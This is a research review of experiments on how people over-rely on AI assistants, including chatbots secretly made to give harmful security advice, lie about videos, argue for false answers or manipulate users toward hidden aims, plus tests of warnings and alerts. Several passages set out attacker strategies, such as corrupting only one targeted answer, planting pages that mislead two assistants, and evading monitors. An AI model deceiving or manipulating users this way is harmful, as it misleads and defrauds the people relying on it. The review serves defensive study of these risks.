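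Players did poorly even though the liars' answers tended to be shorter, vaguer and less helpful. A simple program that looked for these signs picked the right character 75.6% of the time. Players had also been told to expect deception, which a real user usually has no reason to do. An attacker would want a compromised assistant to remain helpful, so these signs may not appear outside the game.

What people report noticing can also underestimate how well they resist manipulation. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them. Eighty per cent did not flag any manipulative replies, yet one kind of warning made people less likely to follow the chatbot's steering without making them flag it more often. People were most likely to flag replies in which the chatbot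 pretended to have human feelings or experiences, but they still followed 73% of the recommendations that came with those replies.

### A security chatbot that turned malicious

Lit and colleagues did let people use an honest assistant first. They recruited 15 people who were not security professionals and told them they were testing a new chatbot. In the study's scenario, the participants had started a job working from home. They used the chatbot for five tasks, in varying order, to set up a Windows laptop. In the first three tasks, the chatbot gave mostly sound advice. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give bad advice, imitating an attacker who had tampered with the model before the company installed it.

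Of the 15 participants, eight followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. With so few participants, the true share of people who would follow at least some could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly everyone. These counts imply that people followed bad advice on 20 of the 30 tasks (eight people twice and four once), but the paper reports that they completed 16 tasks using it. The lower count may leave out people who followed the advice but reported that they had not finished, such as one who left the laptop unencrypted out of confusion.

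The participants' trust depended heavily on the topic:

| Topic | Malicious advice | Trusted | Distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen lock | Turn it off or set the longest possible delay | 1 | 5 |
| Encryption | Leave the work laptop unencrypted | 1 | 4 |
| Password | Use three or four characters, or a familiar name | 2 | 3 |
| Firewall | Open two ports, channels through which other computers can connect | 3 | 3 |
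| Antivirus | Run several antivirus programs at once | 4 | 2 |

People didn't need technical knowledge to doubt the advice about screen locks, because they could easily picture someone walking up to an unlocked laptop with customers' addresses on it. Most also understood why a company would want its data encrypted. The advice to add a second antivirus program was wrong because such programs can interfere with one another, but it sounds like extra protection, and one participant called it "a smart move". Few people knew what a firewall port was, so most had nothing to compare that advice with.

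Some people accepted a chatbot's claim that long passwords were out of date, even though it contradicted years of warnings on a familiar subject. Lit and colleagues suggest that people are so used to websites having different password rules that they took this for another one. A false statement that comes with a reason can apparently override something a person already knows.

Participants who doubted the advice often followed it anyway. One disliked AI and rated the firewall advice as untrustworthy, but still opened the ports. Another had little confidence in the instructions but, having no experience with firewalls, followed them. Two participants distrusted the advice to disable the screen lock but did not infer that the chatbot's next answer might also be bad. They trusted it more on the next task, which was to create a password. One used the names of a person and a pet, and the other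 used a description of the experiment and the current year.

The malicious chatbot's accurate directions to each Windows setting helped it keep people's trust, and participants seem to have treated them as evidence that its advice was good. One person's rating rose after the chatbot correctly explained how to find the screen-lock setting, even though they thought the advice to disable it was wrong. Another lost all trust because they tried to follow the directions in the wrong program. An attacker could exploit this by making everything in a reply correct except the harmful recommendation.

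However, participants distrusted the chatbot more often when it was malicious. Across the tasks with clear ratings, they distrusted it in 17 of 28 cases when it was malicious (61%) and in 8 of 42 when it was honest (19%). Five of those eight cases concerned screen locks, for which the honest chatbot had sometimes suggested delays of 30 or even 45 minutes, so some of the distrust was justified. The comparison is flawed because the researchers partly used people's actions to decide whether a middling rating meant trust or distrust. Even so, it suggests that people could often tell when particular advice was poor. No participant reported suspecting that the researchers had deceived them, and even sceptical participants tended to conclude that the chatbot was mediocre.

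The experiment made it hard for participants to act on such doubts. They had no internet access, so they could not look up whether two antivirus programs are better than one. The written instructions told them to ask the chatbot and base the result on its advice, so someone who opened the firewall ports may have been following the experimenters as much as the chatbot. Lit and colleagues reply that employees face similar pressure when their company gives them a chatbot to use. That is a fair point, but an employee can usually ask a coworker too.

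### A video assistant that began to lie

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which people could check the assistant against its source whenever they liked. The 917 participants, in the United States and Britain, answered nine questions based on short news and history videos about the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. One group had only the videos. A second also had an assistant that had processed them. A third group, of about 300 people, had an assistant that was honest for two rounds of three questions and then began to give plausible false answers.

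The researchers recorded whether each person had watched the part of the video that contained the answer. For the longer videos, which ran from one to five minutes, the share of correct answers was roughly as follows:

| | Watched the relevant part | Did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 86% | 50% |
| Honest assistant | 93% | 85% |
| Deceiving assistant | 81% | 17% |

People who had watched the relevant part were only about five points less accurate with the deceiving assistant than people who had no assistant. For videos under a minute, the loss was about nine points. People who had not watched answered correctly about 20% of the time, regardless of the video's length. They would have done far better without the assistant, because its false answers replaced what they knew or could have guessed. The assistant was right about 10% of the time in that round, so people who relied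 on it did little better than if they had copied every answer.

The figures overstate the effect of watching the video, because people chose whether to watch. Those who did may have been more careful anyway, and some presumably watched because an answer had already seemed odd. But in the deceptive round, people had not watched the relevant part for 45% of questions on short videos and 60% on long ones, so an attacker could succeed without fooling the users who check the source.

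Participants' confidence in each answer averaged about 4.5 out of 5 in every group. It was slightly lower for people who had not watched the relevant part, but having a deceiving assistant made almost no difference. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues were also confident when they missed a hidden error, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether an answer needs checking.

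Participants' behaviour in the study by Møller and colleagues suggests that a few became suspicious of the lying assistant, though the study did not ask them whether they had noticed the deception. When people consulted the assistant about a short video before watching the relevant part, they then watched that part for 27% of questions if the assistant was lying and 15% if it was honest. For long videos the figures were 20% and 14%, a difference that could be due to chance. The lying assistant also saved people less time than the honest one.

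Unlike the experiment by Li and colleagues, this one has a comparison group with an honest assistant. People sometimes check an honest assistant too, so only the extra checking can be a response to the deception. For short videos, the extra checking amounts to about one question in eight. The measure is imperfect because a person can watch a video out of interest, or doubt an answer and submit it anyway. But it shows that researchers can measure suspicion without asking people about it and so making them suspicious.

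### What the experiments have in common

In all three experiments, people had good reason to expect useful answers. The security chatbot gave mostly sound answers for three tasks, and the video assistant did so for two rounds. The agents used by Li and colleagues were never honest, but most participants used AI often, and several said good results had made them less careful. People also used each of those agents for only one task, so none of the three experiments shows how people treat a single assistant that is repeatedly wrong from the start. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examines that case.

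The experiments also covered things few participants could have known, such as which firewall ports to open or how many people have been arrested for a robbery. This is partly a result of the design, but people also use assistants to find out things they don't know, such as their bank's phone number. When people did resist, they had other clues to draw on, such as an obvious physical risk, a strange spelling or a video that contained the real answer.

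Checking was difficult or impossible in most of the tasks, and this seems to matter a great deal. People noticed more when a warning led them to something they could quickly verify. They did fairly well against the lying video assistant when they watched the relevant part of the video, and badly when they relied on the assistant's answers. In the security experiment they could check nothing, and many followed advice they openly distrusted. Together these results suggest that a user's protection depends less on how suspicious she feels than on whether she can easily consult an independent source. None of the experiments isolates that effect, because none randomly assigned people to easy or difficult checking for the same attack.

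### What low stakes leave open

The participants were not risking their laptops or their money, and a wrong answer about the Louvre had no consequences. People may be more careful when more is at stake. Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked less when a task was unimportant or they were in a hurry. One said they would not use AI output directly for high-priority work. But these are people's own accounts of what they do, and self-reported caution was a poor predictor in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

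Prolific participants are paid for completing a study, so they also have a reason to finish quickly. Møller and colleagues acknowledge that they may rely on AI more than the general population does. Outside the laboratory, a victim may also have more chances to recover. A customer who dials a false support number might become suspicious when the person who answers asks for her PIN. The experiments measure whether people accepted bad output, but a fraudster profits only if the victim also completes the later steps.

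Other features of the experiments probably made the attacks easier to notice than real ones would be. The attacks were fixed in advance, and some were crude. A real attacker would have little reason to recommend three-letter passwords when subtler advice would work. Attacks were also very common, affecting two of five tasks with the security chatbot, a third of the questions for the deceived group in the video experiment, and, apart from the faulty agent, every task in the experiment by Li and colleagues. A user who meets one compromised answer among thousands of normal ones has much less reason to look for it.

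## Does experience teach people how far to trust an assistant?

People who use an assistant every day might learn from its mistakes how far to trust it. The experiments above were too short for participants to learn much this way. Newer research suggests that people learn if they soon find out whether each answer was right, and learn little otherwise. But even knowing exactly how often an assistant is right gives little protection against an attacker who corrupts one answer in thousands.

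### Advisers that were always, sometimes or never right

Jones, Wong and colleagues ran four experiments for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 hard questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, choosing between two answers and rating their confidence. One question asked whether a billiard ball is smoother than a scale model of the Earth no bigger than the ball. People in a trial run got only 47% of the questions right.

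Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered them again. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that the company has since withdrawn. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. Over the first four conversations, its answers were always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how many people switched to its answer:

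| Experiment | Fifth question | Feedback after each answer | Adviser right 4 times | Right twice | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Participant sure and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Participant sure and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | Participant sure | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
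| 4, human adviser | Participant sure | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. In the second experiment, about nine people in ten followed the adviser whether it had been right four times or wrong four times. In the third, the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. The third experiment is the best test of feedback because the researchers randomly chose which of its 420 participants received it.

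In the third experiment, the adviser's fifth answer was always false, so the 67% who followed it gave up a correct answer they had been about 95% sure of. Only 38% did so among people whose adviser had been just as accurate but who had received no feedback. Jones and colleagues did not set out to test this comparison, but with about 50 people in each group, chance would rarely produce such a large gap. Feedback protected people from an adviser that was always wrong, but it apparently made them more vulnerable to the first false answer from one that had always been right. An attacker who takes over a good assistant benefits from a similar record of correct answers.

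Participants without feedback resisted some falsehoods. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first four conversations of the third experiment, they accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones. But they did not become warier of the adviser itself. The participants who rejected a security chatbot's advice about screen locks and then took its advice about passwords behaved similarly.

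Even people who knew that the adviser was unreliable could not tell why. In the first experiment, participants whose adviser had always been wrong thought it about equally likely that it had made honest errors (5.7 out of 7) and that it had been told to mislead them (5.9). The difference matters because someone who blames a mistake on ignorance of physics may still trust the assistant with a question about banking.

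### Human advisers and the advantage of the truth

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave feedback to all 263 people who received advice. Across all five conversations, their final answers matched the AI's 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. A good record also helped the AI much more than it helped the human advisers.

The human advisers, though, were other participants with no special knowledge. They argued for an assigned answer, which contradicted their own first answer nearly half the time, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. The experiment shows that a language model can out-argue an ordinary person on such questions, but not that people would prefer it to an expert. Participants were not told in advance which kind of adviser they had, although 94% of those with the AI guessed correctly.

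The truth seems to give an AI little persuasive advantage on things people don't know, which are what they usually consult an assistant about, so that advantage may do little to protect them from false answers. In the fourth experiment, human advisers persuaded 65% of people when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. The AI persuaded 78% and 63%, a difference that could be due to chance. When Jones and colleagues combined all four experiments, the AI's advantage from arguing for the truth was about 17 percentage points for people who had been 90% sure of their own answer and about one point for people who had been 50% sure.

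The exact percentages would probably differ in everyday use. The first three experiments, including the only test without feedback, used students at one American university. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, could not look anything up and had all five conversations in one sitting. Both models are now old, though newer ones probably argue at least as well.

An assistant also doesn't usually give an argument for a phone number. When the adviser in the third experiment gave a one-line answer with no argument, at most 25% of people switched to it. But those people were already sure of their own answer, unlike someone looking up a phone number.

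### How feedback changes trust

People can quickly learn how far to trust an assistant when they get immediate feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people 50 short animations of coloured dots. An AI said which colour had the most dots and gave its confidence as a percentage. Participants judged whether the AI was right and then saw the correct answer. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so the only useful clue was the AI's confidence. With an AI that overstated its confidence, participants judged correctly 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten.

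Participants had much more trouble when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. Their accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of them had still not clearly learned the pattern by the last 20 rounds. An attacker could create this situation by having an assistant present a false answer with high confidence. Users would be even less prepared than these participants, because the assistant's confidence would have been a useful guide until then.

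Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. Let $c$ be the AI's stated confidence and $v$ the participant's estimate of the chance that it is right. Then

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\log\frac{c}{1-c},$$

where $b$ is the participant's general trust in the AI and $w$ is how much weight they give its stated confidence. After each round, trust changes by

$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \alpha(g - v),$$

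where $g$ is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and $\alpha$ is the speed of learning. The weight $w$ changes in a similar way. Participants started with $b$ at about 0.6, so they treated a stated confidence of 50% as if it were about 65%. Without feedback there is no $g$, and $b$ stays where it started. The advisers' persuasiveness followed a similar pattern in the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, where it began high and showed no systematic change.

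The equation also shows how a user can regain trust after an error. If she thinks the assistant is 90% likely to be right, an error lowers $b$ by $0.9\alpha$ and a correct answer raises it by $0.1\alpha$. With the same $\alpha$ for both, about nine correct answers cancel one error. (The participants' actual learning speeds differed between right and wrong answers.)

Caution may fade even faster in practice. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues caught 12 of 24 hidden errors when the coding agent had visibly failed on the task just before, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved only six people, so the true drop could be much smaller. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) found that trust fell as people repeatedly detected misleading explanations, then recovered after a run of honest ones.

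An attacker can take advantage of this recovery. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) found that a malicious assistant that chose when to be wrong could lower the scores of student quiz teams, even though the teams saw the correct answer after every round.

### Why everyday use gives little feedback

People rarely get such clear feedback outside a laboratory. Jones and colleagues point out that people cannot easily spot errors on subjects they do not know, and those are mostly what they ask about. Financial or dietary advice can take a long time to prove wrong. A failed job application has many possible causes besides the assistant's advice, and some historical or personal questions never get a definite answer.

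Records of real conversations also contain few complaints. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used AI models to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. According to the labels, something had gone wrong in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign of a problem. But most of the conversations contained only one user message, so the user had no later message in which to complain. Among longer conversations where something had gone wrong, the user gave no sign of a problem in 50%. Some users may also have noticed the problem and left.

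Newer models make fewer mistakes. Potts and Sudhof had four of them answer 2,000 of the old prompts, and the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. They also report that most of the remaining failures were invisible. We can learn little about users from these results, because no user saw the new answers or could react to them.

An attacker can choose a question on which feedback will come late or never. The customer who calls a fake support number may find out only after losing her money, and the finance director with the planted supplier may never realise there was an error to learn from.

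People who have experienced failures may also take them less seriously. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), participants rated descriptions of agent failures. They rated a failure as less severe, and were more willing to delegate in future, if they had experienced it themselves. The cause could run the other way, since people who often delegate encounter more failures. But earlier research, summarized in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), also found that people who learn about risks from experience give rare events too little weight.

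People don't always discount an assistant's next answer after it appears to make a mistake. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examined cases where an AI contradicted something a participant was at least 90% sure of and the participant barely changed their view. After allowing for differences between participants, they were only 0.7 percentage points less likely to revise their view in response to the AI's next recommendation, a difference that could be due to chance.

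### Judging an answer by how it sounds

People who can't find out whether an answer was right may judge it by its wording. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied on confidently worded answers about 65% of the time. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that people take even a plain, unhedged statement as a confident one. It adds that the people who rate answers often prefer confident ones whether or not they are correct, so training on their ratings can encourage overconfidence.

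Even without an attacker, models' wording was a poor guide to how reliable their answers were. According to *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), most leading models of the time, including GPT-5, were bad at expressing their confidence in words, although careful prompting helped a great deal. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models' confidence matched their accuracy less well when an answer appeared to be their own than when it appeared to come from the user. Current models may be better at this, but better training would not stop an attacker from making a compromised assistant state a falsehood confidently.

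In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, more than 200 participants gave almost the same trust ratings to wrong answers with persuasive explanations as to correct answers with ordinary ones. The most effective explanations resembled an expert's, with a neutral tone and authoritative evidence. People were more vulnerable on harder tasks, where they presumably had less knowledge to check the explanation against.

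People can also be too cautious. In the quiz games studied in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI's help, while it misled them in only 1.7% of cases where they had started with the right answer. The best signs that the AI was correct were a coherent explanation and a correct interpretation of the question, but people's trust depended more on surface features such as quotations. When two AIs agreed on a wrong answer, people gave up a correct answer more than 10% of the time. A planted page that misleads two assistants could therefore be more convincing than one that misleads a single assistant.

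The evidence on length is weaker. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the AI advisers wrote much longer messages than the human advisers and were more persuasive, but they also differed from the humans in knowledge and style. The number of messages in a conversation had little or no relation to whether the adviser succeeded.

### Average reliability and a rare attack

Suppose a user somehow gets perfect feedback and learns exactly how often her assistant is right. The following numbers are invented, but they show why this knowledge would not protect her from a rare attack. An attacker compromises the assistant in 1 session in 1,000. It answers correctly 98% of the time when it is sound and 5% of the time when it is compromised. Its average accuracy is

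$$0.999 \times 0.98 + 0.001 \times 0.05 \approx 0.979.$$

A user who accepts nearly everything looks well calibrated, because nearly everything is right. Attacks lower the assistant's average accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and to distinguish that drop from chance, she would need to know whether roughly 90,000 answers were correct. Most users would also have no bad experience to learn from, since about 90% of people who have 100 sessions would never have a compromised one.

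Errors within a single session are much more informative. A compromised assistant gives a wrong answer 95% of the time and a sound one 2% of the time, so each error multiplies the odds of compromise by $0.95/0.02 = 47.5$. After $k$ answers that she knows to be wrong, with no others checked, the odds are

$$\frac{0.001}{0.999} \times 47.5^k.$$

| Answers known to be wrong | Probability of compromise | Chance that the next answer is right |
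|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 97.9% |
| 1 | 4.5% | 94% |
| 2 | 69% | 34% |
| 3 | 99% | 6% |

If the assistant makes one error, it is probably an ordinary mistake. She could reasonably keep asking it about films, but a 4.5% chance that it is compromised is too high to leave a payment unchecked when checking is easy. After two errors, she should stop relying on it.

The calculation assumes that one error doesn't make another more likely, whether the assistant is sound or compromised. But a sound assistant that misunderstands one tax question may well misunderstand the next. If a sound assistant's first error raised its chance of a second to 50%, the probability of compromise after two errors would be only about 8%. Two errors on unrelated subjects are therefore better evidence of an attack than two on the same subject.

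The table is also based on an attacker who corrupts almost every answer. A more careful attacker would corrupt only the answer that matters, such as the bank's phone number. The assistant's other answers would still be right 98% of the time, so they would give the user no evidence that anything was wrong. Even if she later learned that the number was false, that one error would raise the probability that the assistant was compromised to only about 5%. She would probably assume it was an ordinary mistake and keep using the assistant.

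Average reliability is therefore the wrong measure for a question that an attacker has chosen. The assistant in the example is right about 98% of the time overall but almost certain to be wrong on the one answer the attacker controls, and a thousand correct answers about recipes and films do not make that answer any safer.

### Trusting the situation as well as the assistant

One reply to this argument is that people can adjust how much they trust an assistant from question to question, based on what is at stake, where an answer came from and whether the assistant has asked for something unexpected.

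Suppose 20 of the 1,000 sessions involve a payment, and the attacker targets only those. The chance of compromise is then 1 in 20 in a payment session and zero in the rest. A user who checks only the payment details, against an independent source, could stop the attack with 20 checks instead of 1,000. She does not need to notice anything suspicious or know whether the assistant is compromised.

Some evidence suggests that people adjust in this way. Users interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said they checked important work more carefully, and *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study in German-speaking countries, also found that users adjusted their trust to the context. Both studies rely on self-reports. The programming experiment offers some behavioural evidence that extra care helps. Sixteen people caught the hidden error in one task but missed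 the one in another, and they rated their checking an average of 0.93 points out of 5 higher for the task where they caught it. But the stakes were the same in both tasks, so this does not show that people take more care when more is at risk.

People also take their own knowledge into account. In the combined data from Jones and colleagues, the predicted chance of giving up a correct answer was 82% for people who had been 50% sure of it and 60% for people who had been 90% sure. This is sensible but gives limited protection, since most of the confident people would still have switched.

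The evidence on sources is mixed. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. Li and Aral, however, found no sign that people noticed when a link was broken or irrelevant. None of the experiments described so far compared unexpected requests with expected ones.

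The stakes are probably the hardest of these clues for an attacker to fake. An assistant under an attacker's influence can cite a respectable source and make an unusual request sound routine, but the user already knows she is about to send money. The stakes help less at the start of an attack like recommendation poisoning, which begins with a click that seems harmless, so she would have to be careful when she acts on the recommendation.

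## Which warnings and checks reduce over-reliance?

A warning can reduce over-reliance by making people reject more answers, both right and wrong. The user in the earlier example accepts 95% of an assistant's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Suppose a warning lowers both rates by 20 points. Out of 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, she now rejects 4 more wrong answers and 16 more right ones, and she is no better at telling them apart. A better warning would lower only the rate at which she accepts wrong answers. An experiment in which every answer is wrong cannot distinguish the two kinds of warning, because it doesn't measure how often people reject right answers.

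General caution can be worthwhile when the stakes are high, but it wastes time on ordinary questions. Recent experiments show that some alerts make manipulation less effective, but they don't show whether people who see these alerts still accept good advice.

### Checking against other sources

Yazan and colleagues tested how people use a chatbot when they can check its answers. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot built on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, showed its answer beside each question, with links to sources. Half of its answers were wrong. A button opened a Google search for the question, and participants could also use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

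People still relied heavily on the chatbot. Their odds of choosing the correct option were about eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. Everyone had both the chatbot and web search, so the experiment cannot show how much worse people would have done without the search.

Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never opened one. Participants were about as likely to open one when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong, so they don't seem to have been reacting to anything suspicious in the answer. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult outside sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. One participant used ChatGPT throughout the day and admitted to "kind of blindly" trusting it. The researchers measured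 trust after the task, so the task may have influenced it, although the paper treats it as trust people already had. The chatbot's own links accounted for only 1% of the ordinary web pages participants visited.

The number of ordinary websites people visited did not predict their accuracy. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people started from the chatbot's answer and were satisfied once they found one page that agreed with it. Such pages were easy to find because the researchers picked topics on which web sources conflict and used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. For example, the chatbot sometimes named Venezuela as the South American country with the most plant diversity after Brazil. The correct answer was Colombia, but a Wikipedia article also ranked Venezuela higher. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about checking a phone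 number on a bank's own website. It is more relevant to false claims that already appear on several pages, which an attacker could arrange.

Scepticism didn't make people more discerning either. Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones. Familiarity with terms such as "hallucination" and "token" looked more useful. Participants who knew such terms tended to make better choices when the chatbot was wrong, and didn't do clearly worse when it was right. However, this is only a correlation, and people who know these terms may differ in other ways.

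The researchers also randomly gave some participants a warmer chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. The warm style roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer. Its effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large but fell just short of statistical significance, so warmth probably made people more agreeable in general. The evidence is weak, because the effect was not significant when the researchers analysed all the answers together. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's tone when explaining how they decided whether to trust it. If the effect is real, an attacker could exploit it by instructing a compromised assistant to be friendly.

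### Asking a second assistant

Participants who consulted other AI sources, such as another chatbot or Google's AI summaries, were more accurate overall. Yazan and colleagues suggest that this worked better than web search because an AI can quickly combine several sources, while a single website may mislead. They recommend consulting other AI sources to reduce over-reliance.

Their data give only weak support for this advice. People who generally used more AI sources did better, but a given person did no better on the questions where they used more. People who consult several AIs may therefore be more accurate for other reasons. Using other AI sources also clearly predicted accuracy only when the first chatbot was right. When it was wrong, the relationship was weaker and could easily be due to chance. A second AI may mainly have reassured people about correct answers, which would reduce under-reliance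 but offer little protection against an attacker.

A second assistant is even less useful if it reads the same planted page. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100,000 customers ask for their bank's phone number and 500 receive a fraudster's. Each customer then asks a second assistant and dials only if the two numbers match. If the second assistant's errors are equally rare and unrelated to the first's, it will repeat the false number to only two or three of the 500. But if both assistants draw on similar search results, the second might pick up the fraudster's page 80% of the time, and 400 customers would dial the false number.

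The second assistant would still save the other 100. It helps more when the attack is specific to the first assistant, for example when someone has planted a false preference in its memory. An AI that checks another system's work can also be too trusting. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) investigates whether language models that look for security flaws in software rely too much on reassurances from their tools.

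### An alert during the conversation

Software could try to alert people who don't know when to check. Li and colleagues tested alerts only with faulty or compromised agents, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested them in a conversation that also contained ordinary replies. Poonsiriwong's group preregistered the experiment (recorded their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance).

Each participant received 28 replies from a chatbot while planning a trip to Paris and researching a work presentation. The researchers had scripted manipulation into 10 of the replies, in which the chatbot flattered the user, favoured a brand, claimed to have had human experiences, raised a topic the user hadn't asked about or encouraged something harmful. A separate language model checked each exchange. When it detected manipulation, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked, named the suspected tactic and asked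 the user to reconsider.

The 150 participants were split into five groups of 30. One group had no warning, two had a briefing on manipulation beforehand, and two saw the dog's alerts:

| Group | Manipulative suggestions followed | Manipulative replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Alert that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
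| Alert that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable alert led to a statistically significant drop in how often people followed the suggestions. The groups were small, so the true reduction could plausibly be from about 8 to 28 points. In one case, the chatbot praised a hotel with a lower Google rating and a higher price than the alternative. Half of the people who saw no warning chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw the dismissable alert.

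Yet the alert did not measurably improve people's recognition of manipulation. Those who saw it flagged few replies, perhaps because they saw no point in flagging what the alert had already flagged, but they also reported no more manipulation than the other groups when asked afterwards. A person can therefore resist manipulation without recognizing it. The briefings seemed to help people recognize manipulation more than resist it, although neither effect was statistically significant. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite another experiment in which people recognized that an assistant was steering their purchases and still often chose the product it promoted.

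The experiment does not show whether the alert made people more discerning. Participants also made choices after honest replies, but the paper reports only how often they followed manipulative ones, so someone who started rejecting every suggestion would have scored well. The researchers also counted some unanswered choices as resistance, including 18% of those in the final turn of each task.

In the two groups that saw alerts, the dog barked at about 4 of the 18 ordinary replies and missed about 1 of the 10 manipulative ones, so about 30% of its alerts were false. That may be tolerable when a third of replies are manipulative, but if only one in 1,000 were, the same error rates would produce about 250 false alarms for every correct one.

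### Explaining the manipulation

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested a more detailed alert in an experiment with 488 people. Participants chose a topic they were unsure about and asked a chatbot for advice. Researchers had told the chatbot to pursue a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. For 238 participants, a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative appeared after the third reply. From then on, the DISARM interface tagged replies that used a manipulative tactic. Users could open a tagged reply to see the relevant phrase, an explanation of the tactic and the aim it might serve. The other 250 participants used the same chatbot without the notice or tags.

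Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Agreement moved towards the chatbot's aim by an average of 15.3 points without DISARM and 3.3 points with it. This reduction held after allowing for differences between topics. Participants' confidence in their beliefs rose by about 11 points in both groups.

People with DISARM also rated the advice as more biased (5.55 against 4.30 on a seven-point scale) and trusted the chatbot's good intentions less (3.51 against 5.02). But they challenged its motives in only 4.6% of their messages, and in 40.5% they carried on with the conversation. They more often argued with the advice or asked for something more specific. Arguing with the advice was reliably associated with less movement towards the chatbot's aim, but challenging its motives was not. These are correlations, and people who were harder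 to persuade may have argued more anyway.

The experiment cannot separate accurate suspicion from general distrust, because nobody used DISARM with an honest chatbot. People who saw the alerts rated the chatbot worse on all ten measures, including how capable it was. The researchers did not test the tags and explanations separately, so a single notice saying "this chatbot could be manipulative" might have produced much of the effect. Some participants may also have reported less change because they had just learned the chatbot was trying to change their minds.

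DISARM's false-alarm rate is unknown because its tags came from the chatbot's own plan. Before each reply, the chatbot recorded which tactic it would use, and the interface showed this to the user. No attacker would supply such a plan. Smith and colleagues tried to replace it with a language model that read only the conversation, but the model's agreement with two human judges was between 0.01 and 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges, who had designed the system, scored only about 0.35 to 0.49 with each other. If they cannot agree on which replies are manipulative, it is hard to see how automatic alerts could be reliable.

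The dog may have done better because its task was easier. The scripted manipulation was blunt enough that two human coders mostly agreed on where it occurred, and subtler manipulation would be harder to detect. The researchers also told the dog's model to flag false information stated as fact, but they scripted no replies of that kind. The harmful replies encouraged overeating on holiday or sharing clients' names. A reply that gives the customer a fraudster's number in one neutral sentence contains no flattery or emotional pressure, and a monitor that reads only the conversation cannot check the number.

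### Thinking before accepting the answer

Some interfaces make users think before they can accept an AI's answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces this approach, known as cognitive forcing, to medicine and aviation, where checklists and deliberate pauses interrupt routine judgements. An AI tool might ask users for their own answer before showing its advice, or ask them why the advice might be wrong.

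Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which measures that encourage deliberation reduced over-reliance more reliably than explanations did. But according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, users often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. *Is That Clear?* (2026) also notes that such measures can reduce over-reliance while receiving worse ratings. A company that chooses features by user satisfaction might therefore reject the ones that protect people best.

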